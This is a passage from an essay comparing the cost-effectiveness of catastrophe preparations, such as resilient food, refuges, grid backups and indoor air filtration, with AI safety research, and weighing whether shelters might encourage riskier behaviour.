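If this were right, and the new species were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth about 2,000 times less than most calculations imply. Like MacAskill's 50% estimate for another species, it extrapolates from one case. We could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence did appear, so its appearance here is weak evidence of how long it usually takes. Grilo doesn't extend the argument to AI, because he thinks an AI that wiped out humanity would probably prevent any later species from gaining control.

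### Comparisons with AI safety research

The nearest published comparisons with AI safety research cover recovery measures rather than bunkers. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety with preparing to grow food without normal sunlight. It uses two sets of inputs, one based partly on a survey of researchers and the other chosen by Anders Sandberg. The table gives the averages for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Multiplying the first four rows gives a rough value for the last.

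| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of the future's value that the war would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Share of this loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| Share of the future's value saved | 1.5% | 0.5% |

They assume an average risk of about 5% that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential. They expect about 500 safety researchers to be at work by the time AI becomes dangerous, at a cost of $6 million per career. Doubling the total work would cost an extra $3 billion and avert 3% of the bad outcomes, which by the same rough arithmetic would save 0.16% of the future's value.

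The full simulation draws 32,000 combinations from the ranges around these averages and counts the additional researchers each newcomer attracts. This narrows the gap, but even after $100 million of spending, the next dollar on food would do 6 times as much good as one on AI safety in the survey version and 3 times as much in Sandberg's. For the first dollars, the ratios are 400 and 100, because Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns. On this assumption, going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, so a field that has received almost nothing always looks attractive. The assumption fits research better than construction, because a half-built bunker gives no protection.

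Several inputs favor food. The survey went to 32 researchers and only a quarter replied, including two of the paper's authors, who are connected with the food research. If doubling the safety work averted 18% of AI disasters rather than 3%, the survey version's sixfold advantage would disappear. The arrival of advanced AI would also make the food plans useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If it came in ten years, Sandberg's 75 years of benefit would shrink by almost nine-tenths, and food's threefold advantage in his version would become a disadvantage. Denkenberger and colleagues found that their result held unless they made three to five of the most important inputs pessimistic at once, but they say that uncertainty about the model itself greatly reduces their confidence.

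An earlier comparison shows how much the choice of inputs matters. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues studied plans for surviving a worldwide loss of power, whether from a solar storm, a cyberattack or a deliberate shutdown to stop a rogue AI. One set of inputs came partly from a poll of a conference audience that had just heard a presentation on the subject. The audience's answers implied that $30 million of preparation would prevent 40% of the long-term damage, while Sandberg estimated 3%. The audience and Sandberg also disagreed about how much of the future's value such a disaster would destroy.

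Multiplying the averages as before gives a saving of about 0.5% of the future's value for $30 million with the first set, and 0.004% for $50 million with Sandberg's. The first saving is about 200 times larger per dollar. In the full simulation, the 30-millionth dollar had an 88% chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AI safety with the first set, and about a 50% chance with Sandberg's.

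### Would protection make people take more risks?

Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take more risk when someone else, or some form of protection, will absorb the harm. A company leader with a private shelter might release a dangerous AI system that he would otherwise have held back. Suppose he compares the gain from the release with the chance of disaster multiplied by what he would lose in one. If he cared only about his own life, a shelter that halved his chance of dying would make him accept twice the risk. If his own death were a fifth of what he feared losing, and the shelter protected nothing else, he would accept only about 11% more. (His belief in the shelter is what counts here, so even one that is useless against a superintelligence could have this effect.)

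The best-studied parallel is road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled the benefit of new safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Later studies generally found a much smaller effect. Nobody has comparable data on AI executives, and drivers are only a rough guide to how they behave, since drivers risk their own lives as well as other people's.

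Denkenberger and colleagues roughly estimated how much a food plan for nuclear war might encourage larger arsenals. In the 1980s, research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll from hundreds of millions to billions, an increase of about 1,000%. Nuclear arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which may have reduced the potential damage by 10%. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives 0.01, so a food plan that removed the threat of famine might bring back about 1% of the damage through larger arsenals. The two versions of their model used averages of 4% and 0.4% for this effect. Mikhail Gorbachev cited nuclear winter as a reason for disarming, but the Soviet Union was also running out of money, and a single episode is not enough to separate the two causes.

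Preparing for a catastrophe can also signal that the danger is serious. Outsiders cannot check what AI developers know, so developers who spend their own money on a retreat may be more convincing than those who only give warnings. But many developers also fear war and unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether a retreat reflects worry about AI. A government refuge programme would be a clearer signal, but other countries might misread it. American analysts in the 1970s could not observe Soviet motives directly, and they disagreed about what Soviet civil defence meant. Some took it as a sign that Moscow expected to survive and win a nuclear war, while the CIA concluded in 1978 that the shelters would not embolden Soviet leaders to risk an attack.

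Refuges might also weaken threats of mass death. If a group threatened to kill everyone with a pathogen, a refuge that could outlast the disease would make the threat impossible to carry out in full. But a government would be almost as frightened of losing 99.99% of its citizens as of losing all of them, so the blackmail would still work. A refuge should have more effect on a cult that wanted human extinction, though the cult might respond by attacking the refuge.

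Denkenberger and colleagues raise a similar possibility for power grids. Terrorists who hoped to destroy civilization might give up if they knew that people could manage without electricity, but the same knowledge might lead grid owners to spend less on protecting their equipment. The researchers had no data on either effect, so they assumed the two would cancel out.

### Measures that pay off without a collapse

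Some measures, such as cleaning indoor air, would help in a catastrophe and also earn back their cost in ordinary years. Better ventilation and filters in schools, hospitals and offices remove smoke, pollen and some of the viruses that cause flu, and would do the same to an engineered airborne virus. They would protect even people who had no warning and could not reach a shelter. Filters reliably remove particles, but it is harder to measure how many infections this prevents in a building where people also meet face to face.

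Food resilience is also useful in disasters far smaller than a nuclear winter. Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, estimate that a 10% fall in the world's harvests could cause about 500 million deaths. There would still be enough food for everyone if people wasted less and fed less of it to animals, but prices would rise beyond what the poorest could pay. Drought on several continents, a new crop disease or a regional nuclear war could cause such a shortfall. The 2022 comparison puts the yearly chance of one at about 3% in the survey version and 0.9% in Sandberg's. It also cites an estimate that preparing for such shortfalls would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each. Even the upper figure is very cheap, though the wide range shows that the costs are very uncertain.

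An infrastructure company that kept manual controls and trained people to use them would recover faster from storms and software faults, as well as from an AI-driven attack. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, engineers restored power by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. Hardening the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would cost about $20 billion, according to Denkenberger and colleagues, and protecting it from hackers would cost more.

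They also propose a much cheaper backup for communications. For about $5 million, ten large shortwave stations could broadcast across oceans to 4,000 small receivers, each with its own power supply and a connection to a laptop and printer. About 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport, and the printers could produce instructions for treating water or making farm tools. The network would also be useful when a hurricane or a broken cable cut off a region, provided that people tested it regularly and kept it running.

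People who disagree about the long-term future can support these measures for different reasons. Someone who counts only people alive today would value the lives saved in next winter's flu season. An optimist about the future would also value the slightly lower chance of extinction. A pessimist might dislike that effect but could accept the measures on Rozendal's reasoning, because they mostly limit disasters that humanity would survive anyway.

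The ordinary benefits also help politically, because a minister can point to fewer sick days within a year, while a successful refuge may never produce a visible result. But equipment bought for everyday use only has to meet everyday needs. A school filter that removed 99% of airborne microbes would be excellent against flu, while Horn's shelter for mirror bacteria can let through no more than 1 in 100 trillion. Fewer colds would not justify buying that level of protection, so it needs separate funding.
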